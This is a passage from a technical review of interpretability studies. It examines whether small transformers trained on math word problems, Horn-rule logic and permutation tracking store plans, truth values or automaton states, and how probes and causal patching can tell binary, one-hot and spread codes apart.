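The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks because long problems contain few unneeded quantities. Using the same generator, Puduppully and colleagues counted an average of 2.66 unneeded stated quantities at 15 operations and 1.35 at 23. If a problem has 15 quantities, a probe that always answered "needed" would be right about 82% of the time at 15 operations and 91% at 23. With 20 quantities, it would be right 93% of the time at 23 operations. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't clearly beat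 the baselines on the hardest problems. The re-asked problems are a better test at that length because they have more unneeded quantities, and accuracy on them was 95.9%.

Always answering "no" would score 83% on "depends on" and 92% on "needed and computable next", so Ye and colleagues also report accuracy separately for true and false cases. When the question came last, accuracy on "depends on" stayed at 99% or above for both true and false cases. Accuracy on the true cases of "needed and computable next" fell from 99.3% at 15 operations to 93.4% at 23.

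The probes were also accurate for quantities that the solution didn't need. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model computes which quantities depend on which before the question appears, although no training solution requires the complete set of dependencies. They call this a skill beyond those needed to fit the training data.

They also probed "needed" at every layer of models with up to 20 layers. Probes on early layers did well for quantities close to the one in the question, and probes on later layers did well for quantities several steps away. This suggests that the network traces dependencies backwards from layer to layer, which would favour deep networks. On hard problems with 32 operations and the question placed last, a 20-layer model with 576 coordinates solved 87.4%, compared with 27.3% for a 4-layer model with 1,920 coordinates and about twice as many parameters. Writing out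 steps doesn't remove this need for depth, because the model has to choose its first step before it has written any.

### Probe errors and solution errors

The strongest evidence that the probes measure something relevant to the solutions comes from the model's mistakes. On re-asked problems, the model sometimes reached the correct answer but computed an unneeded quantity on the way. Ye and colleagues checked whether the probe had wrongly marked those quantities as needed. For incorrect solutions, they looked at the first wrong quantity and checked the two "next" probes. With the question last and no random sampling, the probes made the matching error in these shares of cases:

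| Mistake in the solution | Matching probe error | Medium | Hard | Usual probe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded quantity in a correct solution | Marked as needed | 51–68% | 76–83% | 4–10% |
| First wrong quantity | Marked as computable next | 24–30% | 36–43% | about 1% |
| First wrong quantity | Marked as needed and computable next | 48–58% | 53–59% | 1–2% |

The usual error rates combine true and false cases, so the comparison is imperfect, but the differences are far too large to be a coincidence. The probe for "needed" runs before the model writes the first sentence, so some of these mistakes are predictable.

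Ye and colleagues' figures support a weaker conclusion than their claim that wrong solutions mainly stem from errors in the model's internal record of what it can compute next. The "computable next" probe was usually right about the quantity that the model got wrong. The "needed and computable next" probe was right about half the time, and in those cases the model wrote the quantity anyway. Random sampling can't explain this, since the model always picked the most likely token. The probes and the solution must depend on at least partly different computations.

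The match in the last row could also arise if the probe simply detected which quantity the model was about to write. The result for "needed" is harder to explain this way, because the unneeded quantity may come several sentences later.

### Stored or computed on request

Ye and colleagues conclude that, by the end of the problem and question, the model has the full list of needed quantities. The probe can't establish this timing, because the appended quantity name passes through all 12 layers and can attend to the whole problem. The model might trace that quantity's dependencies only because its name was appended.

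The order of the text makes this a serious possibility. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so when the question comes last, the hidden states over the problem's sentences can't record what is needed to answer it. A complete list would have to be stored in the few tokens of the question itself. At the appended name, the model only has to compute a single bit, which it can do by combining the question with the earlier sentences.

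For "depends on", the probe's input also resembles the training data. The model has learned to read a problem and a question that names a quantity, then find what that quantity depends on. The probe supplies a problem followed by two names. The model could treat the first name as the question and the second as a candidate dependency, and the trained embeddings could make the markers look more like a question. Success this way on quantities that training questions never ask about would still be interesting, but it wouldn't mean that the model had worked out all the dependencies in advance.

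A network of this size can solve many problems without writing out the steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained the same kind of 12-layer model to give only the answer. It solved 98.2% of problems with five operations, 84.6% of those with eight, and 24.7% of those with 15. Always answering 0 would score about 15%. Determining whether a quantity is needed takes no arithmetic, so it should be easier than solving the problem.

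Ye and colleagues fitted the same probes to a transformer with random weights and got much lower accuracy except on the hardest problems. They needed this check because *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* shows that a random transformer can learn modular arithmetic, decimal addition and looking up items in the prompt when only its embedding layers are trained. The lower scores suggest that V-probing relies on what the model learned in training. But they don't show whether the trained model stores the answer or computes it on request. A random network hasn't learned to trace dependencies, so it would fail in either case.

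Later work with V-probing has the same limitation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, applied a rank-4 version to pretrained models, with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Probes on a random network mostly stayed close to guessing, but on one logic task they reached 57%, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for the pretrained model. They also prove a limit on how many random labels a probe can memorise. If the trained parameters hold P bits of information and there are N training examples with random yes-or-no labels, expected training accuracy is at most

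1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) · P/N)

This helps to rule out memorisation, but it doesn't apply when a short rule generates the labels, as one does for "needed". It also doesn't address what the frozen model might compute. The paper describes the probe's accuracy before the model generates any text as a measure of the model's capacity for reasoning in a single forward pass, which is a better description of what V-probing measures than "stored plan".

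*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises a similar question about simple sums. Probes could often recover the first digit of the correct sum even when the model gave a wrong answer. The probes might have found a stored result, or they might have learned to add the numbers themselves. The paper favours an intermediate explanation, in which the probe refines partial, noisy information about the result.

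In iGSM, the link between probe errors and solution errors is good evidence that the probe uses some of the same computation as the solution, but it also doesn't distinguish a list stored at the question from an answer worked out at the appended name. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of dependency, it will do so both when the probe names a quantity and when the model writes the solution, even if it stored no bit in between. The results from different layers fit both explanations too. Each layer at the appended name can read only the layers below it at earlier positions, so a stored list would become available gradually, just like an answer worked out at the name.

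When the question comes last, an experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by blocking the appended name's attention to the problem's sentences but not to the question. If the probe still worked on an otherwise unchanged model, the question's hidden states must already have contained the dependency information. If accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, the model had probably been using the sentences to compute the answer at the name's position, although blocking attention might also have disrupted the model in other ways.

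### Short solutions and the end of the chain

Ye and colleagues see the model's minimal solutions as further evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment and found two reasons to doubt this. One is that all the training solutions were minimal. When they trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity, only 40.2% of its solutions at 15 operations were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the standard model.

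Every training question also asks about the end of the dependency chain. In the marsh problem, a model that computes everything leading to the organs per marsh therefore produces the same solution as a model that selects what the question needs. Asking about salivary glands instead distinguishes the two, because "needed" changes from 111110 to 111000 and the last two steps become unnecessary. Puduppully and colleagues found that the model tended to compute those steps anyway, but almost never computed the walruses.

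Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, the share of solutions that included an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7% after re-asking. In larger problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities included were steps toward the original question's answer, although such steps made up only 18–28% of the unneeded quantities available.

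This weakens the original argument, but most solutions stayed minimal after re-asking. A model that always computed towards the end of the chain would have failed far more often. Probes could also still decode "needed" with 93–96% accuracy on re-asked medium problems with the question last, which suggests that the question matters. The model seems to select quantities for the question it is given, with a bias towards the kind of question it saw in training.

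The replication was less accurate on long problems. At 23 operations, 39.7% of solutions had a correct answer and valid steps, compared with the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues reported. Doubling the training raised this only to 41.3%. Two runs of the same recipe differed by ten points in answer accuracy, so some of the gap may be chance. Puduppully and colleagues examined the written solutions, not the activations, so their work doesn't replicate the probing.

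### From decoding a plan to changing it

The study supports the first two of the four claims about a bit in a limited form. The planning properties are decodable, and nearly linearly separable, in the model's hidden state after it receives a quantity's name. The study doesn't show this for the hidden states the model has when it solves a problem normally. It also doesn't show a list of bits, because one classifier handles every quantity and the appended name determines which bit it returns. Getting the string 111110 for the marsh problem would require running the probe six times.

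The study doesn't test whether the encoding is binary, and a histogram of V-probing scores wouldn't be enough to establish this. An ordinary linear probe leaves the hidden states unchanged, but training a V-probe can change the embeddings, and thus the hidden states, in ways that push the "yes" and "no" cases apart. The probe itself could therefore produce two clean peaks in the histogram.

Whether the model uses the probed values causally is also untested, and V-probing makes this difficult to test. The classifier's direction applies to an appended token that is absent when the model writes a solution, so there is nothing at that position to patch. An experimenter would first have to find a direction in the ordinary hidden states. With a small fixed set of names, they could fit one linear probe per quantity at the end of the question. If the model uses these values, switching off "needed"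 for the organs per manatee should make it skip the sentence that computes that quantity, or at least try to, and switching it on for the walruses should add a sentence about them.

Researchers have run such tests on other systems. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding the probes' vectors to a game-playing agent's internal state made it form and carry out worse plans. The paper also reports interventions designed to make the agent act optimally in levels where it otherwise wouldn't. The agent isn't a language model, but these interventions provide a kind of evidence that the iGSM study lacks.

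A successful probe doesn't guarantee that steering along its direction will work. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could decode the carries in addition problems, both in the prompt and partway through the chain of thought, but steering the model along the probes' directions didn't change the carries correctly.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows how patching can help distinguish a stored plan from information a model looks up when needed. It tested pretrained models on rhyming couplets, where the first line's last word determines the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching could change the rhyme at that word in earlier layers and at the line break from around layer 30, so the model had passed the constraint to the line break before it began the second line. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching worked at the word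 but not at the line break, which suggests that these models kept looking back at the word as they wrote.

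## Truth values spread across the problem in trained logic models

Two of the models that wrote couplets kept attending to the rhyme word instead of copying the rhyme forward. A proof state could be stored in a similar way, with each proposition's truth value at the words that name it and no complete list anywhere. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, by Vompa and Tammet, reports signs of this layout in small transformers trained on Horn rules, where truth values are linearly readable at many positions. This doesn't show that the stored values are binary or that the models use them.

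### One vector or many positions

Suppose the player in the crafting problem has a sheep but no log, and the question is whether they can make a fishing rod. In the one-layer construction, the last position would end up holding the whole state, 111000. In the spread layout, every mention of an item has its own bit, and each round of forward chaining updates them all:

| Text of the problem | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
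|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: sheep | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sheep → wool | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| wool → string | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| log → stick | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| string, stick → fishing rod | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Question: fishing rod | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the single vector, each proposition needs its own coordinate or direction. Here, the word at each position already identifies the proposition, so all 11 positions can use the same direction for "true". A probe at the last token might therefore find only the answer, even if the model had worked out every truth value. To change the value for "string", an experimenter would have to edit two positions.

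The BERT weights that Zhang and colleagues set by hand use a version of this layout. The separator token after each rule stores the rule's premises and conclusion, each as a vector that identifies the proposition plus one Boolean value. Attention matches each premise with the same proposition in the conclusions of other rules and fetches its value, which arrives as 0.8 to 1 for true and 0 to 0.2 for false. The MLP then sets the rule's conclusion to

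10·[ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)]

where a, b and c are the values of the three premises. Rules with fewer premises get dummy ones that are always true. For the fishing rod, string and the dummy contribute at most 1 each and stick at most 0.2, so the sum is at most 2.2 and the result is exactly 0. If all three premises are true, the sum is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. Each rule checks its own premises, and no position needs the whole proof state.

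### Answers with and without written steps

Vompa and Tammet trained Llama-style models from scratch, with 8 to 128 layers and 256-dimensional hidden states. Training problems had up to 30 propositions and took up to six rounds of forward chaining. Test problems went up to 60 propositions and 12 rounds. The models had to decide whether a given proposition was provable, either answering directly or writing out a derivation first.

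Each training sequence contained a problem, a direct answer and a chain of thought. An attention mask let the direct answer and the chain of thought attend to the problem but not to each other. Tokens within the problem could attend in both directions, unlike in ordinary language models. The spread layout benefits greatly from this, because an early mention of string could not otherwise reflect a rule that appears later.

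The models trained on rule-priority problems, the kind that produced the worst transfer for BERT on long derivations. On label-priority problems with up to 30 propositions, their accuracy in per cent was:

| Layers | Direct, up to 6 rounds | Chain of thought, up to 6 | Direct, 7–12 rounds | Chain of thought, 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
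| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Vompa and Tammet say a model closes the gap between direct and chain-of-thought accuracy when, in that model and all models with more layers, direct accuracy stays within one percentage point of chain-of-thought accuracy at every depth. On these problems, the gap closed at 48 layers for up to six rounds and never closed for 7–12 rounds. They conclude that chain of thought remains necessary for derivations longer than those in training. The one exception was on rule-priority problems with up to 60 propositions and 7–12 rounds, where the 128-layer model scored 88.9% directly and 81.0% with a chain of thought.

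Extra layers helped only when training included the written derivations. Without the derivations, direct accuracy on label-priority problems with up to six rounds was 65.6% with 8 layers and 61.6% with 32. Training on derivations that name the intermediate conclusions evidently helped the models answer directly as well. Extra width helped less than extra depth. An 8-layer model with about as many parameters as the 128-layer one reached only 90.6%.

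Forty-eight layers is a lot for six rounds, since the hand-set BERT needs only one layer per round. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues studied GPT-2-style models on problems with two to four reasoning steps. They found that as the number of steps increased, the models needed linearly more layers and exponentially more training data. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that forward chaining alone doesn't explain why their models needed so many more layers.

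### A probe that needs no truth labels

A direction that means "provable" at the output may mean something else in an earlier layer, because layers can rotate the space in which they store information. Vompa and Tammet correct for this with Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best fits one set of points onto another. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of training problems and collect the hidden states from layer ℓ and from the last layer as the rows of two matrices, H_ℓ and H_L.
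2. Find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖H_ℓR − H_L‖. Such a matrix can rotate or reflect the points but preserves all lengths and angles. If H_ℓᵀH_L has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ.
3. Multiply a hidden state from a new problem by R, normalise it as the model would before its output, and compare it with the output vectors for "provable" and "unprovable".
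4. Do this at every token, and check the result against a logic solver's verdict on the proposition named there.

The alignment fits one layer to another with a rotation in 256 dimensions, which has 32,640 free parameters. The fit uses no truth labels, so the probe can't memorise truth values as an ordinary probe might. The probe's output depends on the sign of a linear function of the hidden state, because the normalisation only rescales the coordinates by fixed weights and divides by a positive number. A high score would therefore be good evidence of linear separability, but not of a two-valued code.

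The F1 score rose with the number of layers on problems within the trained depth. Vompa and Tammet graph this rise and interpret it as a sign of forward chaining, with intermediate conclusions becoming readable across the problem statement. The F1 scores need a baseline for comparison, because a probe that always answers "provable" would score 0.67 if half the propositions were provable.

A low score in a shallow model is also ambiguous, because the probe could miss truth values that are readable along another direction. R is the best rotation for the hidden states as a whole, but it may not map the truth values onto the output vectors. Some of the rise in F1 could therefore come from better alignment. Training ordinary linear probes on the same layers would test this.

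### Direct answers or chain of thought

The probe uses the direct mode's output vectors, but the hidden states it reads in the problem statement are the same whether the model answers directly or writes a derivation, because tokens in the problem can't attend to either answer. Both modes can therefore use any truth values stored there, though the F1 scores don't show that either mode does.

These hidden states also can't track progress through a chain of thought, because they are complete before the model writes its first step and don't change afterwards. If the model has worked out the crafting problem by then, string's bit is already on while the model is still writing the step for wool. The bits record what can be proved, whereas a proof state records what the chain has derived so far. Any record of progress would have to be in the text or in the hidden states of the chain's tokens.

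### Answers that need no intermediate truth values

The models may also reach some answers without working out every truth value. From sheep → wool and wool → string, a model can derive the new rule sheep → string and use it to prove string from sheep without marking wool as true. Each layer of merging can double the length of the chain that one rule covers, so a chain of δ one-premise rules takes about log₂ δ layers instead of δ. When rules have several premises, the number of premises in a merged rule can grow exponentially.

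Vompa and Tammet found signs of both methods in an 8-layer model. They applied the probe to the queried proposition at each layer and noted when its output settled on the right answer. With one-premise rules, this happened after about log₂ δ layers, or three layers for a six-round problem. With three-premise rules, it took about δ layers. They conclude that the model need not have learned a single classical algorithm. Given these layer counts, intermediate truth values should be easier to find when rules have several premises. Separate F1 scores for the two kinds of problem would test this.

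### Shortcuts that resemble truth values

A model can also learn to guess whether a proposition is provable, using features such as the number of rules. In Zhang and colleagues' rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of problems with 80 rules, and for 99.1% of problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and an average number of premises in a narrow range. Balancing that one combination would have required at least 56 times as much data. Balancing only the number of rules, for problems with up to 80, raised BERT's accuracy on six-round label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* that language models learn to reason without written steps by using shortcuts, which work on familiar patterns but don't generalise.

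Vompa and Tammet reduce the problem with matched pairs of problems that look alike but have opposite answers. To make an unprovable proposition provable, they add a rule that completes a proof and remove another rule with the same conclusion. In the other direction, they remove rules or facts until the proof fails, and usually put a harmless rule or fact in place of each one. If φ is a list of surface statistics and the two problems differ by Δφ, a linear classifier with weights w can separate them by a margin ε only if

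‖w‖ ≥ ε/‖Δφ‖

The more alike the two problems are, the larger the weights have to be, and regularisation penalises large weights.

In the rule-priority data, the pairs reduced the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of rules that conclude the queried proposition from 0.49 to 0.13. With the same number of training examples, the pairs raised the average direct accuracy of 8-layer models on label-priority problems from 76.9% to 85.1% over three runs, though the gain varied a lot between runs. Vompa and Tammet note that a model might still learn to tell altered problems from original ones and use a different shortcut for each.

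This kind of shortcut could produce what looks very much like a truth-value code. Suppose a model marks an item as available if it is a given fact or the conclusion of a one-premise rule. In the crafting problem above, it would mark sheep, wool, string and stick. Only the mark on stick would be wrong, so a probe that read these marks would have an F1 of 0.86 over the six items. The marks could be perfectly two-valued without the model doing any chaining.

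Changing the starting item would expose this shortcut. If the player has a log instead of a sheep, wool and string become unavailable, but the shortcut still marks both as available and F1 falls to 0.67. Vompa and Tammet's pairs are designed so that statistics do not predict the answer to the question. But the probe's F1 covers every proposition, and among those the question does not ask about, having many rules that conclude a proposition probably still predicts that it is provable. A stricter test would use pairs in which the intermediate truth values change and check whether the probe's readings change with them.

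Still, the deeper models can't have relied only on shortcuts specific to rule-priority data. In that data, the answer correlated at 0.43 with how often the queried proposition appeared, but in the label-priority data the correlation was −0.07. A model that relied on this correlation would have transferred badly, but the 48-layer model correctly answered 99.9% of the label-priority problems within the trained depth. Vompa and Tammet also measured the probe's F1 on label-priority problems.

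### Linearly represented and linearly readable

Vompa and Tammet argue that truth values have to be linearly readable because the model must check them to apply a rule. That is a stronger condition than being linearly represented. A set of propositions is linearly represented if the hidden state is a sum

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if proposition i is true and 0 if not, and vᵢ is that proposition's vector. Proposition i is linearly readable if it is linearly separable, so that a linear probe can recover xᵢ from h.

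The base-4 code from the 1999 network adds one number to its total for each known fact. The facts are therefore linearly represented in a single dimension, but only the sheep is linearly readable.

Linear readability also takes more dimensions. Vompa and Tammet cite results for n possible features, of which s are active at once. Nonlinear decoding can work with on the order of s·log(n/s) dimensions, while linear reading can need on the order of (s²/log s)·log(n/s). Ignoring constants, the linear figure is about nine times the nonlinear one for 30 true propositions in one vector, and less than three times for the three premises of one rule. This favours the spread layout, in which a position needs to check only a few truth values at a time. It doesn't prove that the models had to use that layout, because with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 150 propositions, a single vector could give each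 proposition its own perpendicular direction.

The distinction suggests another explanation for the rising F1. Shallow models might represent truth values in a form that no linear probe can read, and deeper models might have enough layers to convert them into a linearly readable form.

### Testing whether the models use the truth values

Vompa and Tammet did not trace the truth values causally. They point out that doing so with nonlinear probes runs into a problem described in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). That paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. An invertible function, called the alignment map, converts the hidden state into new coordinates, some of which represent a variable in the algorithm, such as "string is available". The experimenter replaces those coordinates with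 their values from another run and converts the result back into a hidden state. The test succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every network passes this test for every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the hidden states can lead to every possible output. The map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, assigns whatever value the algorithm needs, and after the replacement selects a hidden state that produces the required output. In one experiment, such maps achieved 100% success on language models with random weights, on a task that requires choosing the right person's name to complete a sentence. Simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so a map's complexity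 may be informative.

The spread layout can still be tested causally despite this dilemma, because restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem, as Sutter and colleagues note. The Procrustes probe already provides a direction for each layer. An experimenter could patch in string for a player who has only a log, as in the single-bit test for the crafting problem, but change the reading only in the fishing rod's rule.

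A positive result would still need controls. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they act like the variable the experimenter is looking for. More expressive maps make this more likely, and in one case a subject's gender came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The Procrustes direction is less prone to such effects because it comes from matching layers and the model's own output vectors, not from a search for successful interventions.

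Vompa and Tammet also added a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its role, such as fact, premise or conclusion. Ordinary language models, including the pretrained Mistral and Gemma models in which researchers have traced reasoning circuits, have to infer these roles from the text. Because the embeddings of a given fact already indicate its truth before the first layer, F1 scores for derived propositions alone would be more informative. Vompa and Tammet list the role labels, the short synthetic problems and the models' small size among the study's limitations.

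## Other discrete and graded codes: automaton states and search frontiers

A model can track its progress without storing a separate value for each proposition. It could use a one-hot code, with one symbol for the whole state, or a weighted set of items. Researchers have found signs of both in small trained networks. A linear probe can often recover binary values from a code that doesn't store them as separate bits, so researchers need other tests to tell these codes apart.

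### One symbol out of sixty

A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of states, and its current state and next input determine its next state. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to imitate automata with 60 states. In the hardest task, each input is one of the 60 even permutations of five objects, and the state is the combined effect of all the permutations so far. Each permutation has its own token. The other two tasks are addition modulo 60 and a combination of permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5. The prompt lists the inputs, and the model writes the state after each one.

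For the analysis, they trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on sequences of 2 to 20 inputs and patched activations between prompts that lead to different next states. The parts that mattered most were the first layer's MLP at the position of the next input and the last few layers' MLPs at the final position. Attention heads carry the input to the final position. On average, the last MLP supplied 72% of the increase in the correct state's output score.

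Each next state depends on the previous state and the next input, which gives 3,600 possible pairs, with 60 leading to each state. Zhang and colleagues took each neuron's 60 top-ranked pairs and compared them with the 60 pairs for each state. In the last MLP, 90.0% of neurons matched a state with an F1 of at least 0.2 (at least 12 of 60 pairs correct), and 15.5% matched one perfectly. These figures may overstate how selectively the neurons fire. The procedure multiplies a neuron's activation by how strongly its output favours the state that the pair leads to. If the ranking uses this product, a neuron that fired equally for all 3,600 pairs would still match one state perfectly.

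A second measurement is the overlap between two prompts, which is the number of neurons active in both divided by the number active in either. In a perfect one-symbol code, the overlap is 1 when the prompts lead to the same state and 0 when they don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's average score was 0.991. A list of bits would score much lower, because if each state had a six-bit label and each bit that is on had its own neurons, two different states would share about a third of their active neurons. The last layers therefore seem to have something close to a separate group of neurons for each state.

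However, the groups are not fixed. On average, only about 25% of the last-layer neurons assigned to a state were among the most active when the model produced that state. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different steps use different neurons.

The code in the last layers also reflects what the model is about to write. A model that chooses among 60 tokens has to single one out just before its output, whatever it stores elsewhere.

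### When the model relies on its activations

The model evidently keeps its state between steps in the text, updating the state it last wrote. When experimenters made an early state in the chain wrong but left the most recent one correct, the next prediction was still almost always right. When the most recent state was wrong, accuracy fell to about 0.017, or 1 in 60.

After training on chains with such mistakes, the model's accuracy following a wrong state rose to 0.896, apparently because it learned to retrieve the correct state from its own activations. The model had already computed that state one position before the wrong token, in order to predict it, and the hidden state there still encoded it. Probes at the final position could decode the correct next state with an accuracy of 0.943. Blocking last-layer attention to the earlier position reduced the probe scores to nearly zero, but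 made little difference in a model trained without mistakes. A transformer can therefore use a state stored in its activations, but this one did so only after training on chains whose written states were sometimes wrong.

Another version of the training data left out some of the written states. Linear probes could then decode the next three states from the hidden state at the last position. Suppressing the first of the three reduced the probe scores for the second to nearly zero, which suggests that the model computes them in sequence, layer by layer.

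The model did not learn the automaton completely, even though it had a separate group of neurons for each state. A version trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs solved 99% of sequences with 20 inputs, 53% with 23 and none with 30. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, solved all of them.

### Symbols without written steps

A transformer that can't write down its states may track fewer distinct states than the task has. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) trained models to output the running product of a list of permutations directly at each position. The 12 even permutations of four objects fall into three classes of four, called cosets. From the 17th position on, a four-layer model identified the right coset 99.96% of the time but the right permutation only 24.98% of the time, as if it were guessing among the coset's four members. Linear probes on its hidden states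 also recovered the coset, but did little better than chance at identifying the permutation within it.

The classes are those one can compute without knowing the order of the inputs. For the 24 permutations of four objects, the only such distinction is usually whether the permutation is odd or even. The model then tracks a bit, but the bit comes from the algebra of the task and gives only a small part of the state.

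*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* found that language models trained to compose permutations consistently learn one of two mechanisms. One closely resembles an associative scan, which combines neighbouring permutations, then repeatedly combines the results. In such a scan, a hidden state in a middle layer holds the product of one stretch of the input, and this product usually differs from the current state.

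CODI uses six vectors in place of written reasoning steps. On two-step problems, probes could decode the intermediate value, one of 50, from all six. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tested whether restoring a single hidden state from the correct run could recover the answer after an early input was corrupted. Restoring the state at the marker just before the six vectors could recover every answer. Restoring it at the first vector recovered about 80% of answers, and at the second about 70%. Restoring it at later vectors recovered none, although probes could still decode the value there.

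On problems with four or more steps, probes could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate values. When the arithmetic used a prime modulus instead of 50, the intermediate values largely disappeared and accuracy fell. The paper's explanation is that multiplication modulo 50 often sends several values to the same result, so the model can discard some information about earlier inputs. With a prime modulus, multiplying by a nonzero number keeps every value distinct, so all the earlier inputs still affect the result.

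These probes still don't show how the 50 values are encoded. A linear classifier could pick out each value even if all 50 were points on a circle, which needs only two dimensions.

Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, build the one-hot code into the model. Their task follows a single object through a list of permutations. If there are three places, an object in the second is (0, 1, 0). Attention gives each permutation a a weight o_a, and the model computes its scores for the next place as

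z = (Σ o_a M_a) e_s

where e_s is the one-hot vector for the current place and M_a is a learned matrix for permutation a. Suppose the matrices are already correct, and attention is split equally between a permutation that swaps the first two places and one that changes nothing. An object in the first place then gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The scores become one-hot only when attention settles on one permutation.

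Early in training, the matrices learn a mixture of the permutations. Attention then concentrates on the right one, which lets the matrices learn their separate permutations, and accuracy on the final state rises sharply. Forner and colleagues derive equations that closely match how attention and the matrices change in simulations. Their model shows how gradient descent can learn to update a one-hot state, but not whether training would produce that code, because the one-hot vectors are fixed.

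### Reading bits from a code that has none

Suppose a model has to remember whether the player has string and whether they have a stick. There are four possible states:

| State | One-hot code | Bit code |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1000 | 00 |
| String only | 0100 | 10 |
| Stick only | 0010 | 01 |
| Both | 0001 | 11 |

A linear probe can read string perfectly from the one-hot code, even though no single coordinate stands for it, because the sum of the second and fourth coordinates is 1 when the player has string and 0 otherwise. The sum of the third and fourth does the same for stick. Both sums are always exactly 0 or 1, so even a histogram of raw scores would show two clean spikes.

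The same thing happens with any number of states, provided that their points μ₁, …, μ_k are affinely independent. Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line, and four if they don't lie in one plane. In general, the vectors (μᵢ, 1) must be linearly independent. The equations

w·μᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, k

then have a solution for every choice of the labels yᵢ. Every yes-or-no labelling of the states, even a random one, therefore has a linear probe that returns exactly 0 or 1. This meets Quigley's condition for an exact readout, for all labellings at once.

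A hidden state with 768 coordinates can hold up to 769 affinely independent points, and any binary labelling of such points has an exact linear readout. The 60 automaton states and the 64 possible subsets of six crafting items are both well within this limit. With more points, some labellings are no longer linearly separable, but many still are. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that nearly all labellings of 1,024 points in general position in 768 dimensions are linearly separable, and almost none of 2,048 points. Ten propositions have 1,024 possible subsets and eleven have 2,048. A linear probe could therefore recover ten separate bits from a model that stores only one symbol per subset, though with randomly placed symbols it would rarely recover eleven.

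Zhang and Li trained a GRU, another kind of recurrent network, on the 60 even permutations of five objects. In one case, the network tracked 20 classes of three permutations each, and the average hidden states for these classes formed an approximate dodecahedron in a three-dimensional subspace. Swapping the three components between two runs also swapped the classes and affected later predictions, so the network was using this discrete code. Linear probes in that subspace could read few yes-or-no properties from the code, because a flat boundary in three dimensions can produce at most 2,320 of the 1,048,576 possible yes-or-no labellings of 20 points.

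*PermuFormer* (2026) describes a similar failure in a transformer trained on permutations. Linear probes could decode a permutation's number of inversions (pairs of items in the wrong order) from the initial representation of the prompt. They could decode whether that number was odd or even only once the model was generating tokens. If the hidden states lay along a line in order of the number of inversions, odd and even would alternate, and no single threshold could separate them. *PermuFormer* notes that the information may have been present all along.

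### Telling the codes apart

One simple test is to train a linear probe for "exactly one of string and stick". In the one-hot code, the sum of the second and third coordinates gives the answer. In the bit code, no straight line separates 10 and 01 from 00 and 11. A linear probe can represent 14 of the 16 possible labellings of two bits, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 labellings of four bits. A failed probe is therefore evidence against a one-hot code, but a successful probe isn't evidence for one, because an MLP could add a third coordinate for "both" to the bit code. The four points would then be 000, 100, 010 and 111, which are affinely independent, so a linear probe could represent any labelling of them.

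Testing the probe on a combination left out of its training gives clearer evidence. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for string on the first three states and tests it on "both". In the bit code, the probe learns to read the first coordinate and classifies "both" correctly. In the one-hot code, the fourth coordinate was 0 throughout training, so if its weight starts at zero, it stays there, and the probe outputs only its constant b for "both". That constant is negative because two of the three training states were negative, so the probe wrongly outputs "no". A stricter test would also keep the combination out of the model's own training, which would show whether the model can use it as well as represent it.

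The two codes also respond differently to editing one bit. In the bit code, adding (0, 1) gives a stick to a player who has only string, changing 10 to 11. In the one-hot code, the difference between the average state with a stick and the average state without one is (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Adding it to 0100 gives (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both probes still return 1, as if the edit had worked, but the entries for "string only", "stick only" and "both" are now equal. Changing the size of the edit doesn't help, because it always changes "stick only" and "both" by the same amount.

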